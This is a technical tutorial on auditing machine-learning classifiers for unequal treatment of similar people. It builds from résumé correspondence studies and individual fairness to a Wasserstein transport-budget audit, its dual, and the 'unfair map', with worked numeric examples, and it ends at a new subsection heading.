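# Auditing a classifier for unequal treatment of similar people with a transport budget

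## Individual fairness and the idea of auditing by comparison

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. A bank may use one to mark loan applications "approve" or "refuse", and a court may use one to mark defendants as likely or unlikely to reoffend. Developers usually build classifiers by machine learning, which fits them to records of past cases, so they can inherit unfairness from those records. A transport audit checks a finished classifier for one kind of unfairness, the unequal treatment of people who are alike in the respects that matter for the decision. The auditor measures how much the classifier's average performance worsens when similar people replace those in a test set, with a cap on the total amount of replacement. The method takes its reasoning from a type of field experiment in labour economics and its mathematics from optimal transport, the theory of the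 most efficient way to move material from one arrangement to another.

### Correspondence studies

Economists struggle to detect hiring discrimination with ordinary survey data because an employer sees far more of an applicant than a researcher does. Two workers who look identical in the survey may have looked quite different to the person hiring. A correspondence study avoids this problem by using fictitious applicants. The researcher writes the applications, decides at random which of them signal a given trait, and counts the replies.

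In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago newspapers with 4,870 made-up résumés. They sent most employers two stronger and two weaker résumés. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a name such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones and the other a name such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records and dropped those that people in Chicago did not associate with the expected race. The résumés sent to each employer differed in more than the names, but random assignment made the two groups similar on average in experience, schooling and everything else, so a gap between their average callback rates could be attributed to the names.

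Résumés with White-sounding names drew a callback 9.65 percent of the time, compared with 6.45 percent for those with African-American-sounding names, a ratio of 1.5. The researchers estimated that a White-sounding name raised the callback rate as much as eight more years of experience would. A better résumé helped White-named applicants more. Their callback rate rose from 8.5 to 10.8 percent, while the rate for African-American names rose from 6.2 to 6.7 percent, an increase that chance could easily produce.

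Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged several limits. They counted callbacks, not job offers or wages. They varied names, which some employers may not have noticed or read as a sign of race, and they did not study jobs that people find through friends. When they compared callbacks within single ads, about 88 percent of employers treated the two sets of names equally, mostly because they called nobody back; 8.4 percent favoured the White names and 3.5 percent the African-American ones. The evidence of discrimination therefore comes from the average across employers. If one employer called Emily and not Lakisha, that alone would not show whether the name, the rest of the résumé or luck was responsible.

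A classifier is an easier subject than an employer, since an auditor can submit the same résumé twice with nothing changed but the name. Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *SENSEI*, rewrote the résumé study in this form. Let $h$ be the decision rule, equal to 1 for a callback and 0 otherwise, and let $T$ be the operation that swaps the name on a résumé $X$ for one of the other kind. The measure of discrimination is then the share of résumés whose outcome changes, $P\{h(X) \neq h(T(X))\}$. (This is not quite what Bertrand and Mullainathan measured. If the swap cost eight applicants in a hundred their callback and won one for three others, the callback rates would differ by five points, although eleven outcomes had changed.)

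In both versions the auditor picks $T$ beforehand. An auditor who suspects names will test only names, and will miss a classifier that reacts to postcodes or to a women's college. The transport audit replaces the fixed swap with a search over many possible changes, so the auditor must specify which changes leave a person comparable to who they were before.

### Individual fairness

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave that statement its standard form. Their principle is that people who are similar with respect to a task should receive similar outcomes, and computer scientists now call it individual fairness. In the notation of the audit literature, a classifier $h$ is individually fair if

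$$d_y(h(x_1), h(x_2)) \le L \cdot d(x_1, x_2) \quad \text{for all } x_1, x_2.$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the classifier's inputs for two people, and $h(x_1)$ and $h(x_2)$ are its outputs. The similarity metric $d$ is a distance that is small when two people are alike for the purpose of the task. The function $d_y$ measures how far apart two outputs are, for instance the difference between two credit scores. The Lipschitz constant $L$ is a positive number that sets how much outputs may differ for a given distance between people. With $L = 2$, two applicants who are 0.05 apart may have scores that differ by at most 0.1. Two applicants at distance zero must get the same output whatever $L$ is.

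In any finite set of people who are all some positive distance apart, every classifier satisfies the inequality for a large enough $L$. The condition can therefore rule out a classifier only once somebody has fixed $L$, or if the metric places some people with different features at distance zero.

The original version by Dwork and colleagues had no $L$, because the scale of the metric served the same purpose. They also had the classifier assign each person a lottery over outcomes and required the lotteries of two people to differ by no more than the distance between them. A definite yes and a definite no are at the maximum statistical distance of 1, so a classifier that gave only definite answers would have to give the same answer to any two people less than 1 apart. With lotteries, the chance of a loan can fall gradually from one applicant to the next. Giving everybody the same lottery always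 satisfies the condition, so a classifier can be individually fair and useless. Dwork and colleagues therefore looked for the classifier that serves its owner best among those that meet the condition.

Nearly all the moral content is in the metric $d$. Two people a small distance apart may still differ in sex or race, so Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, prefer to call them "comparable". The distance also can't be found simply by subtracting one person's recorded attributes from another's. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives the medical example of a young, obese person and an old, fit one, whose records have little in common but who may have a similar risk of stroke. Dwork and colleagues wanted the metric to be public and open to dispute, perhaps set by a regulator, and they conceded that justifying access to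 one was among the hardest parts of their proposal. Auditors today mostly estimate it from data or specify it by hand.

### Why group averages are not enough

Most work on fairness in machine learning concerns group fairness instead, the requirement that some average, such as the approval rate or the error rate, be similar across groups such as men and women. Averages of this kind are easy to estimate. They can also come out equal while a classifier treats people arbitrarily. Suppose four people apply for a loan and all four would repay it:

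| Applicant | Work | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| First woman | salaried | approved |
| Second woman | self-employed | refused |
| First man | salaried | refused |
| Second man | self-employed | approved |

Half the women and half the men get a loan. Every refusal here is a mistake, so the error rates are equal too. But if the applicants' other details match, the salaried woman and the salaried man differ only in sex, and only one of them gets a loan. The same is true of the self-employed pair, except that the loan goes to the other sex.

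Dwork and colleagues describe a less artificial case, in which some firms whose hiring practices are audited make sure to interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the strongest ones. The interview rates look fine, and the firms can later use the poor interview results as an excuse for hiring nobody from the minority.

Individual fairness would rule out both practices, but an auditor cannot check it directly, because the inequality covers every possible pair of people and the auditor sees only a sample. As Yurochkin and Sun point out, a sample will generally not reveal a violation confined to a set of cases with probability zero. The auditor therefore has to settle for testing whether the requirement holds on average, much as the résumé study did.

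### From pairs of people to shifting mass

To build the average version, the auditor first collects audit data, which are labelled cases not used to train the classifier. Each case consists of an input $x$ and a label $y$, the correct answer, such as "repaid". The auditor also chooses a loss, a number that measures how badly the classifier does on one case. The simplest choice is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The auditor needs only query access (also called black-box access) to compute the loss. This means the auditor can submit inputs and see the outputs, while the owner can keep the classifier's internal parameters secret.

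An auditor can picture the audit data as one unit of mass spread evenly over the cases. With $n$ cases, each starts with mass $1/n$, and the average loss is the sum of each case's mass times its loss. The four loan applicants hold a quarter each and have losses of 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the average is 0.5. Now the auditor moves the salaried woman's quarter to the salaried man, which does the same job as swapping the name on a résumé. Under the metric the population has not changed, because one salaried applicant has replaced another, but the average loss rises to 0.75.

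If the auditor could move mass anywhere, almost any imperfect classifier would look terrible, because the auditor could move all the mass to its worst mistake. The audit therefore needs a penalty for moving mass between people who are not alike, and the Wasserstein distance supplies it. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest total penalty for rearranging the mass of one into the other.

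Take two cases, A and B, with the same label and a distance of 0.5 between them, and let the cost of moving a unit of mass be the squared distance, 0.25. One distribution, $P$, has 0.7 of its mass on A and 0.3 on B. The other, $Q$, has half on each. To turn $P$ into $Q$ one can move 0.2 from A to B, at a cost of 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. One could also move 0.3 from A to B and 0.1 back again, which leads to the same result and costs 0.1. The Wasserstein distance counts only the cheapest plan, so here it is 0.05. In general

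$$W(P,Q) = \inf_{\Pi} \int c(z_1, z_2)\, d\Pi(z_1, z_2),$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are cases with their labels, $\Pi$ is a plan that says how much mass goes from each case to each other case, and "inf" stands for the lowest total cost (strictly, the greatest lower bound) among all plans that use up exactly $P$ and deliver exactly $Q$. The transport cost $c$ is the squared similarity distance when the two labels agree and infinite when they differ. Somebody who repaid a loan can thus never stand in for somebody who defaulted, however alike their applications. Many textbooks take a square root at the end when the cost is a squared distance. The audit papers leave the cost as it is.

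The Wasserstein distance between two distributions depends on how far mass must move between cases under a chosen metric. If the metric ignores sex but takes account of employment, moving a quarter of the mass from the salaried woman to the salaried man gives a distance of zero, while moving it to a self-employed man gives a positive distance. Adding up the differences in mass case by case would be simpler, but it would count the two moves as equally large.

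Dwork and colleagues had already used a distance of this type, the earthmover distance with the plain distance as the cost, to find how far the outcome rates of two groups can diverge when a classifier meets their individual fairness condition. If no two people are more than 1 apart, and statistical distance is the measure for lotteries, the largest possible gap is exactly the earthmover distance between the groups. Individual fairness therefore brings nearly equal rates when the groups are similar under the metric, but it may not when, for example, one group has mostly low credit scores and the metric counts credit scores. In a transport audit, the distance is instead between the audit data and the same data after the auditor has moved some of it.

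### The origin of the transport audit

Yurochkin and colleagues first posed the auditor's problem in 2019 as a search for the rearrangement of the audit data that most increases the average loss within a fixed transport budget. They intended it as a step towards training fairer classifiers. Xue, Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness*, turned the search into a statistical test. Journalists and other investigators had compared summary statistics between groups, such as the rates at which a risk score wrongly flagged Black and White defendants, but could not tell a systematic difference from chance variation in the sample. A finite set of cases will nearly always show some gap, even when the classifier is fair. Xue and colleagues therefore wanted a procedure that let the auditor set the chance of a false alarm in advance. Their test covered data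 with a finite number of possible cases, and Maity and co-authors extended the approach to continuous features in 2021.

### Disparate treatment in law and in the audit papers

Both founding papers call what the auditor finds "disparate treatment", a phrase from American employment law, where it has a narrower meaning. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against people because of their race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that disparate treatment requires proof of a discriminatory motive, though a court can sometimes infer the motive from "the mere fact of differences in treatment". The case concerned a trucking company where 13 of the 1,828 long-distance drivers were Black or Spanish-surnamed, and the government supplemented these figures with testimony about more than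 40 specific incidents. The Court contrasted disparate treatment with disparate impact, where a practice that is neutral on its face falls more harshly on one group and business necessity does not justify it. A plaintiff claiming disparate impact need not prove motive.

In the audit papers, disparate treatment means that a classifier has different losses on similar cases, regardless of anyone's motive. A classifier might do badly on one set of applicants only because its developers had few of them in the training data. In *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, Xiang and Raji (2019) criticise a related usage. Computer scientists often apply the term to any decision rule that takes a protected attribute as an input. Xiang and Raji argue that an algorithm cannot have intentions, and that it is unclear whether the legal concept applies to the non-human parts of a system. Legal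 scholars also disagree about the human parts. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) reports that Hellman thinks a model may sometimes use protected attributes lawfully, because the test is intent. It reports that Bent applies the same test but concludes that combining racial data with a fairness constraint shows an intent to treat races differently.

The audit does not fit disparate impact neatly either. That doctrine starts from unequal outcomes between groups, but a classifier can treat similar people differently even when group outcomes are equal, as in the example of the four loan applicants.

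In June 2026 the U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, decided to prioritize disparate treatment, which it equates with intentional discrimination. Under its *National Enforcement Plan* (2026), the EEOC will no longer bring or continue lawsuits based on disparate impact. Days later the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional, though the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the opinion neither amends Title VII nor binds the courts. An auditor who hopes to interest the EEOC would therefore need evidence of intent, which a rise in average loss does not provide. The employer's response to the audit result, such as continuing to use the classifier unchanged, might be relevant to motive, but the auditor would have to look for evidence of it in the employer's records rather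 than in the classifier's outputs.

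## The largest loss increase within a transport budget

Moving the salaried woman's quarter of the mass to the salaried man raised the loan classifier's average loss from 0.5 to 0.75. The auditor can raise it further, still at zero transport cost. The self-employed man got his loan and the self-employed woman did not, so if his quarter also moves to her, all the mass is on people the classifier gets wrong. The average loss is then 1, and no other rearrangement gives a higher one. In general, the auditor looks for the largest rise in average loss from moves whose total transport cost stays within a budget.

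Write $P_n$ for the distribution of the audit data, $\ell(z)$ for the loss on case $z$, and $\varepsilon$ for the budget. Xue and colleagues state the auditor's problem as

$$\max_{P}\; E_P[\ell] - E_{P_n}[\ell] \quad \text{subject to} \quad W(P, P_n) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $E_P[\ell]$ is the average loss when the cases follow the distribution $P$. The maximum runs over all distributions, including those with mass on cases that nobody has observed. Its value is the audit value, $\psi$. When the auditor computes it from the audit data rather than from the population behind them, Xue and colleagues call it the FaiTH statistic, short for Fair Transport Hypothesis. The loan classifier has an audit value of 0.5 even with $\varepsilon = 0$, because both moves are free under a metric that ignores sex.

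Problems of this form come from distributionally robust optimisation, a branch of operations research in which a planner makes decisions without fully trusting the data. For example, a shop might choose the stock order that does best under the worst distribution of demand close to last year's sales. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, interpret the budget as the largest error in the data against which the planner wants protection. An auditor uses the same mathematics but has no decision to choose, because the classifier already exists. In an audit, the distributions within the budget represent populations comparable to the audit data, whether or not anyone believes that one of them is the true population.

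### The increase in loss and the level of loss

Yurochkin and colleagues earlier bounded the worst-case loss itself. They call a classifier $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-distributionally robustly fair if $E_P[\ell]$ is at most $\delta$ for every $P$ within the budget. Since the average loss $E_{P_n}[\ell]$ does not depend on $P$, the same rearrangement maximizes both the loss and its increase, and the worst-case loss is the average loss plus $\psi$.

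The verdicts can still differ. Suppose a bank refuses everybody although 70 percent of applicants would repay, and count each error as a loss of 1. The average loss is 0.7. All applicants with the same label have the same loss, so no permitted move raises the average, and $\psi = 0$. That seems right, since the bank treats similar people alike. With $\delta = 0.2$, however, the bank fails the definition of Yurochkin and colleagues because its loss exceeds 0.2. A classifier that errs on 2 percent of the audit data and on 12 percent after the worst rearrangement would pass, even though its loss rises by 0.1.

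Yurochkin and colleagues acknowledge that their definition requires accuracy as well as similar treatment, which suits someone who wants to train a classifier for both. They use the loss increase instead when they prove that their training method works. The increase is the better measure for an audit, though it does not completely separate fairness from accuracy. If each error counts as 1, the loss on a case that the classifier already gets wrong cannot increase, so $\psi$ cannot exceed the share of cases that the classifier gets right.

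### Why labels stay fixed and distances are squared

The auditor can never move mass between labels. Suppose two applicants submit identical forms and the bank approves both, but one repays and the other defaults. The classifier treated them alike, but its loss is 0 on the first and 1 on the second. If mass could move between them, the audit value would be positive, and the auditor would be measuring how hard it is to predict repayment.

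Fixed labels also let the auditor compute the loss on a hypothetical applicant, whose correct label nobody has observed. Because moving mass does not change its label, the auditor uses the label of the real applicant where the mass started. This assumes that comparable applicants would have the same repayment outcome.

Neither founding paper gives a reason for squaring the distance, but one reason is that it favours short moves. If the transport cost were the plain distance, moving all the mass by 0.1 would have the same total cost as moving a tenth of it by 1. With squared distances, the total cost is 0.01 for the short moves and 0.1 for the long one. The budget therefore allows more total movement when the auditor moves many people a little, between cases that are comparable. Long moves are still possible because the budget caps only the average cost.

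Kuhn and colleagues give a second reason, which matters when features have no upper limit. Suppose a single audit case sits at position 0 on an infinite line, and the loss is zero up to position 1 and then rises one for one with position. Let the transport cost be the distance moved and the budget be 0.5. The auditor can send a tenth of the mass to position 5 and gain 0.4, or a hundredth of it to position 50 and gain 0.49. The gain can get arbitrarily close to 0.5 but never reach it, so no worst distribution exists, and the nearly worst ones put a tiny share of the mass on an absurd case. With squared distances and the same budget, the best plan sends an eighth of the mass to position 2, for a gain of 0.125. Kuhn and colleagues show that a worst distribution always exists for costs of this kind if the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions. One also always exists when the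 set of possible cases is finite.

Xue and colleagues call $W$ the 1-Wasserstein distance, but because of the squaring, it would be the square of the 2-Wasserstein distance in most of the optimisation literature. A theorem stated in that literature for a radius $r$ applies to the audit with $\varepsilon = r^2$.

### Why the budget measures transport

A common alternative to the Wasserstein distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on the ratio of the two distributions' mass at each point and ignores how far apart the points are. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, compare the brightness levels in a washed-out photograph with those in the true picture and in a version too dark to make out. The divergence from the washed-out photograph is 5.05 for the true picture and only 2.33 for the dark one, so any limit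 loose enough to include the true picture also includes the dark one. The true picture is closer in Wasserstein distance, at 30.7 compared with 84.0 for the dark one.

An audit that used the divergence would not compare similar people. The divergence is infinite whenever mass moves to a case absent from the data, so the auditor could only reweight existing cases. Giving the mistakes more weight raises the average loss of any classifier that is right about some people and wrong about others, even one that treats similar people alike.

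### The problem for a finite set of cases

Xue and colleagues work with a finite number $K$ of possible cases. Let $f_i$ be the share of the audit data at case $i$, $\ell_i$ the loss there, $c_{ij}$ the cost of moving a unit of mass from $i$ to $j$, and $\Pi_{ij}$ the mass that the auditor moves from $i$ to $j$. Mass that stays where it is counts as $\Pi_{ii}$ and costs nothing. The problem becomes

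$$\psi(f) = \max_{\Pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}(\ell_j - \ell_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\Pi_{ij} \le \varepsilon, \qquad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = f_i \ \text{ for every } i,$$

with $\Pi_{ij} = 0$ wherever the cost is infinite.

The Wasserstein distance no longer appears in the problem, because the auditor can search over transport plans directly. The distance to a distribution is the lowest transport cost of any plan that produces it, so a distribution is within the budget exactly when some plan within the budget produces it. The objective and constraints are linear in the unknowns $\Pi_{ij}$, so the problem is a linear program, which standard software solves reliably.

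A small example fits on paper. Four audit cases have weight 1/4 each, and three of them have one useful move:

| Case | Loss | Loss after the move | Gain | Cost per unit of mass | Gain per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 10 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 2.5 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 3 |
| D | 0.40 | none | none | none | none |

No move increases the loss on D, perhaps because the classifier already does as badly on D as on any similar person. The average loss is 0.25, and the budget is 0.03.

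The auditor should use the budget first where each unit adds the most loss, which is at A. Moving all of A uses 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01 of the budget and adds 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10 to the average loss. Moving all of C, the next best choice, would use 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04, but only 0.02 of the budget remains, so the auditor moves only half of C, which adds 0.125 × 0.48 = 0.06. That uses up the budget, so B stays where it is. The audit value is 0.16, and the average loss rises from 0.25 to 0.41.

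C comes after A even though C has the largest gain. If the auditor had started with C, the loss increase within the budget would have been 0.09 instead of 0.16.

### The dual problem

Every linear program has a companion, called its dual, that gives upper limits on the answer. We can use the dual to show that no plan gets more than 0.16. Here is the derivation for the audit.

Take any plan that satisfies the constraints and any number $\nu \ge 0$. The unspent part of the budget, $\varepsilon - \sum c_{ij}\Pi_{ij}$, is never negative, so adding $\nu$ times that amount to the gain cannot lower it:

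$$\sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}(\ell_j - \ell_i) \;\le\; \nu\varepsilon + \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\,(\ell_j - \ell_i - \nu c_{ij}).$$

On the right, each unit of mass that starts at $i$ contributes the bracket for its destination $j$. It cannot contribute more than the bracket for the best destination, and the amount of mass that starts at $i$ is $f_i$. So the right-hand side is at most

$$\nu\varepsilon + \sum_i f_i \max_j\,[\ell_j - \ell_i - \nu c_{ij}],$$

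where $j$ ranges over the destinations with finite cost. The plan has disappeared from this expression. Whatever $\nu$ is, the expression is therefore an upper limit on what any plan can achieve. The dual problem is to find the lowest such limit. For linear programs with a finite answer, the lowest limit equals the maximum itself, a fact known as strong duality. The audit has a finite answer because the auditor can always leave everything in place and no loss is infinite. Hence

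$$\psi(f) = \min_{\nu \ge 0}\Big\{\nu\varepsilon + \sum_i f_i \max_j\,[\ell_j - \ell_i - \nu c_{ij}]\Big\}.$$

A search over $K^2$ unknowns has become a search over one. In the four-case example each maximum is either the net gain from the useful move or zero for staying put:

| $\nu$ | $\nu\varepsilon$ | A | B | C | D | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.245 |
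| 2.5 | 0.075 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

The last column is $\nu\varepsilon$ plus a quarter of the sum over the four cases. It is lowest at $\nu = 3$, where it equals the 0.16 that the plan achieved, so no plan can do better. Values of $\nu$ between the rows don't give a lower total. Just below $\nu = 3$, raising $\nu$ adds 0.03 per unit through the budget term and removes (0.04 + 0.16)/4 = 0.05 per unit through A and C, so the total falls. Above 3, C no longer has a worthwhile move and A removes only 0.01 per unit, so the total rises.

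In the original paper, Xue and colleagues print the dual with the sign of $\nu$ reversed, so the transport cost is added to the loss at the destination instead of subtracted from it. On the four cases, the printed version gives 0.245, which is what the auditor could achieve with no budget limit. The corresponding formula in Gao and Kleywegt subtracts the cost, in agreement with the derivation above.

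The formula also shows that $\psi$ is concave in the shares $f_i$, because the expression in braces is linear in them for a fixed $\nu$, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. (Xue and colleagues call $\psi$ convex, apparently by a slip.) Suppose an auditor merges two data sets of equal size. Keeping the best plan for each half has an average transport cost of at most $\varepsilon$, so the audit value of the merged data is at least the average of the two separate values. It may be higher, because the auditor can shift budget to the half where it increases the loss more. Concavity also implies that if the data are a random sample from a finite set of possible cases, the FaiTH statistic is on average no higher than the audit value of the population.

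### The price of transport

The number $\nu$ at which the dual reaches its minimum is the extra loss the auditor would gain per extra unit of budget. In the example, the next bit of budget would go to C, which yields 3 units of loss per unit of budget, so $\nu$ is 3. Raising the budget from 0.03 to 0.031 would increase the audit value from 0.160 to 0.163.

As the budget grows, the good moves run out and the price falls:

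| Budget $\varepsilon$ | What moves | Audit value $\psi$ | Price $\nu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | half of A | 0.05 | 10 |
| 0.01 | A | 0.10 | anything from 3 to 10 |
| 0.03 | A and half of C | 0.16 | 3 |
| 0.05 | A and C | 0.22 | anything from 2.5 to 3 |
| 0.06 | A, B and C | 0.245 | anything from 0 to 2.5 |
| 0.10 | A, B and C | 0.245 | 0 |

The largest loss increase grows by 10 per unit of budget just below a budget of 0.01 and by 3 per unit just above it, so its slope at 0.01 is ambiguous. Such corners complicate the statistics of the test. Beyond 0.06, more budget doesn't increase the loss any further, so the slope is zero.

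Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) show in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the worst-case loss is a concave function of the budget for transport costs in general, so the diminishing returns in this example also occur in others. As with merged data, the loss is concave because an auditor with a budget halfway between two others can always use half of the plan for each.

### Continuous features

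With features such as income, which can take any value, the auditor chooses among infinitely many destinations. The dual hardly changes:

$$\psi = \inf_{\nu \ge 0}\Big\{\nu\varepsilon + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sup_{x}\,\big[\ell(x, y_i) - \ell(x_i, y_i) - \nu\, d(x, x_i)^2\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $(x_i, y_i)$ is the $i$-th audit case with its label, and $x$ ranges over all possible inputs. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, and separately Zhao and Guan, proved the result for finite data with the plain distance as the cost. Blanchet and Murthy, and Gao and Kleywegt using a different proof, extended it to other costs and to any reference distribution.

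Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann prove a version that requires a positive budget and an upper semicontinuous loss, which means that the loss takes the higher value wherever it jumps. The second condition matters little in practice, because if the loss takes the lower value on the decision boundary, the auditor can choose a point just beyond it and use almost the same amount of the budget.

The problem is manageable because some worst distribution, or at least a nearly worst one, is about as simple as the audit data. This is a little surprising, since Kuhn and colleagues point out in their 2019 tutorial that even computing the Wasserstein distance can be intractable, including between a uniform distribution on a high-dimensional cube and a distribution on two points. Searching for the best $x$ for each case is still hard, because the loss of a complicated classifier can have many peaks. How an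 auditor searches depends on whether the classifier's gradients are available.

### The unfair map

Once the auditor knows the price, every audit case can be dealt with on its own. For case $i$ the best destination is

$$T_\nu(x_i) = \arg\max_x\,\big[\ell(x, y_i) - \nu\, d(x, x_i)^2\big],$$

the input with the greatest loss net of transport cost. Yurochkin and colleagues call $T_\nu$ the unfair map. It gives the auditor something more concrete than a number: a list of audit cases, each beside a comparable case on which the classifier does worse. Some destinations may lie where there are no audit data, so the map can expose unequal treatment that comparisons within the data would miss.

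The paper's example is a set of points on a plane, with a large group on the left and a small one on the right. Group membership is the protected attribute, so the metric ignores horizontal distance. An ordinary classifier fitted to all the points mostly follows the large group and does poorly on the small one. The unfair map moves points sideways, with hardly any vertical movement, and the loss rises sharply. The auditor can tell from the direction of movement which attribute is responsible.

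The map depends on the price, which in turn depends on the budget. In the four-case example, B moves only once the budget exceeds 0.05. An auditor with a budget of 0.03 would not list B among the people affected, even though a comparable person does worse. The price can also change the choice of destination. Suppose A had a second possible move with a gain of 0.60 at a cost of 0.20. At $\nu = 3$, the near destination nets 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28 and the far one nets 0.60 − 0.60 = 0, so A goes to the near one. A goes to the far one only when the price falls below 1.25. Moves with zero cost are the exception, since the price does not change what they net.

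Yurochkin and colleagues describe the worst case as a distribution on $n$ points, with each audit case sending its whole mass to one of them. This description fails in the example. At $\nu = 3$ the net gain from moving C is exactly zero, so the map does not determine whether C should move. Moving all of C would exceed the budget by 0.02, and leaving all of it in place would give an audit value 0.06 below the maximum, so the correct solution splits C and moves only part of its mass.

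Gao and Kleywegt prove that whenever a worst distribution exists, there is one on at most $n + 1$ points, in which at most one audit case divides its mass between two destinations. When budget use is penalized at the right rate, each case has a set of equally good destinations, some of which use more of the budget than others. Choosing what fraction of each case goes to each destination is then a linear program whose only shared constraint is the budget, and such a program has a solution in which at most one case needs a fraction other than 0 or 1. In the example, the worst distribution has five points: the destination of A, the original positions of B and D, and the old and new positions of C.

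Kuhn and colleagues recount in the tutorial that earlier proofs needed $n + 3$ points and then $n + 2$, and they show by example that $n$ points are not always enough. Their example modifies the single case at position 0, using the plain distance as the cost and ending the line at position 2. With a budget of 1, moving half the mass to position 2 raises the average loss by 0.5, while moving all of it together reaches only position 1, where the loss is still zero.

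The split hardly matters for large data sets, because ignoring it loses the auditor at most $1/n$ times the largest possible gain. For a thousand cases, when each error counts as 1, that is at most 0.001.

With that loss the worst case has a simple form, which Gao and Kleywegt work out for the equivalent problem of moving probability out of a region. Moving any correctly classified case to the nearest input with the same label that the classifier gets wrong raises its loss by exactly 1. The auditor sorts the correct cases by their distance from such an error and moves the closest first until the budget runs out. Each move uses an amount of the budget equal to its distance squared. Suppose that, among ten cases, the four correct ones closest to an error are at distances 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the budget is 0.01 per case, or 0.1 in all. The first three moves use 0 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The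 fourth needs 0.09, so the remaining 0.05 covers five ninths of it. The audit value is (3 + 5/9)/10, or about 0.36.

### How large an increase a given budget allows

An increase of 0.16 sounds like a lot, but whether it is depends on the budget. Suppose the loss is $L$-Lipschitz in the similarity metric, which means that for two cases with the same label it differs by at most $L$ times the distance between them. Then for any plan within the budget

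$$\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}(\ell_j - \ell_i) \;\le\; L\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\,d_{ij} \;\le\; L\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\,d_{ij}^2} \;\le\; L\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

The middle step holds because an average distance is at most the square root of the average squared distance. It follows that $\psi \le L\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. In the tutorial, Kuhn and colleagues derive the same bound for Wasserstein distances in general.

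The dual also gives the bound $L\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, by an argument that Xue and colleagues use in a proof. Moving a case a distance $t$ adds at most $Lt - \nu t^2$ after the transport penalty, and the maximum of this expression is $L^2/(4\nu)$, at $t = L/(2\nu)$. The dual is therefore at most $\nu\varepsilon + L^2/(4\nu)$ for every $\nu$, and setting $\nu = L/(2\sqrt{\varepsilon})$ makes this bound $L\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. At the optimal $\nu$, the term $\nu\varepsilon$ in the dual cannot exceed $\psi$, so the optimal $\nu$ is at most $L/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

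In the four-case example, A's loss rises by 0.40 over a distance of 0.2, a slope of 2. If no other pair is steeper, the limit is $2\sqrt{0.03}$, or about 0.35. The actual value is 0.16, less than half the limit.

The limit grows with the square root of the budget. For a loss with $L = 1$, it is 0.01 at a budget of 0.0001, 0.1 at a budget of 0.01 and 0.5 at a budget of 0.25. The same classifier can therefore look harmless or alarming depending on the budget the auditor chose. The units of the metric matter just as much. If the auditor multiplies all distances by 10, every transport cost rises by a factor of 100, and the old budget allows only the changes that a hundredth of it allowed before. An audit value is meaningless unless the auditor also reports the budget and the metric.

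The inequality also provides a test of the individual fairness condition. Suppose the classifier outputs a probability and the loss is the absolute difference between that probability and the 0 or 1 label. If the probabilities satisfy the condition with some constant $L$, so does the loss. An audit value of 0.16 at a budget of 0.03 then rules out any $L$ below 0.16/√0.03, or about 0.92. The unfair map gives a stronger lower bound on $L$ here, because the move of A alone rules out any $L$ below 2. The audit value understates the worst pair because it averages over all the cases.

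A finite $L$ alone gives little reassurance. Yurochkin and colleagues assume a finite $L$ in their proofs, but they warn that $L$ may be far larger than the constant in the fairness condition and that most models that meet the assumption are not individually fair in any meaningful sense.

When each error counts as 1, there is usually no finite $L$ for continuous features, because the loss jumps at the decision boundary. Small budgets can then raise the loss more. Suppose a classifier gets every audit case right, and the distances to the nearest error are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Moving all the cases within distance $t$ of an error has a transport cost of $t^3/3$, so a budget of $\varepsilon$ moves a share $(3\varepsilon)^{1/3}$ of them. A budget of 0.01 produces an error rate of 31 percent, and a budget of 0.0001 still produces nearly 7 percent. The calculation would be the same for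 a lender who approves loans strictly by an income cutoff and ignores sex and race, if income is part of the metric and the applicants lie at these distances from the cutoff.

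## Searching for the worst case with queries, data points or gradients

The unfair map sends each audit case to the input where the loss, net of transport cost, is greatest. Finding that input can be easy or nearly impossible. If the features take only a few values, the auditor can try every combination. Otherwise the auditor has to search among the people already in the audit data or move each case step by step in a direction that raises the loss. The step-by-step search normally needs more than query access, so the classifier's owner partly determines which method the auditor can use.

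### Trying every possible case

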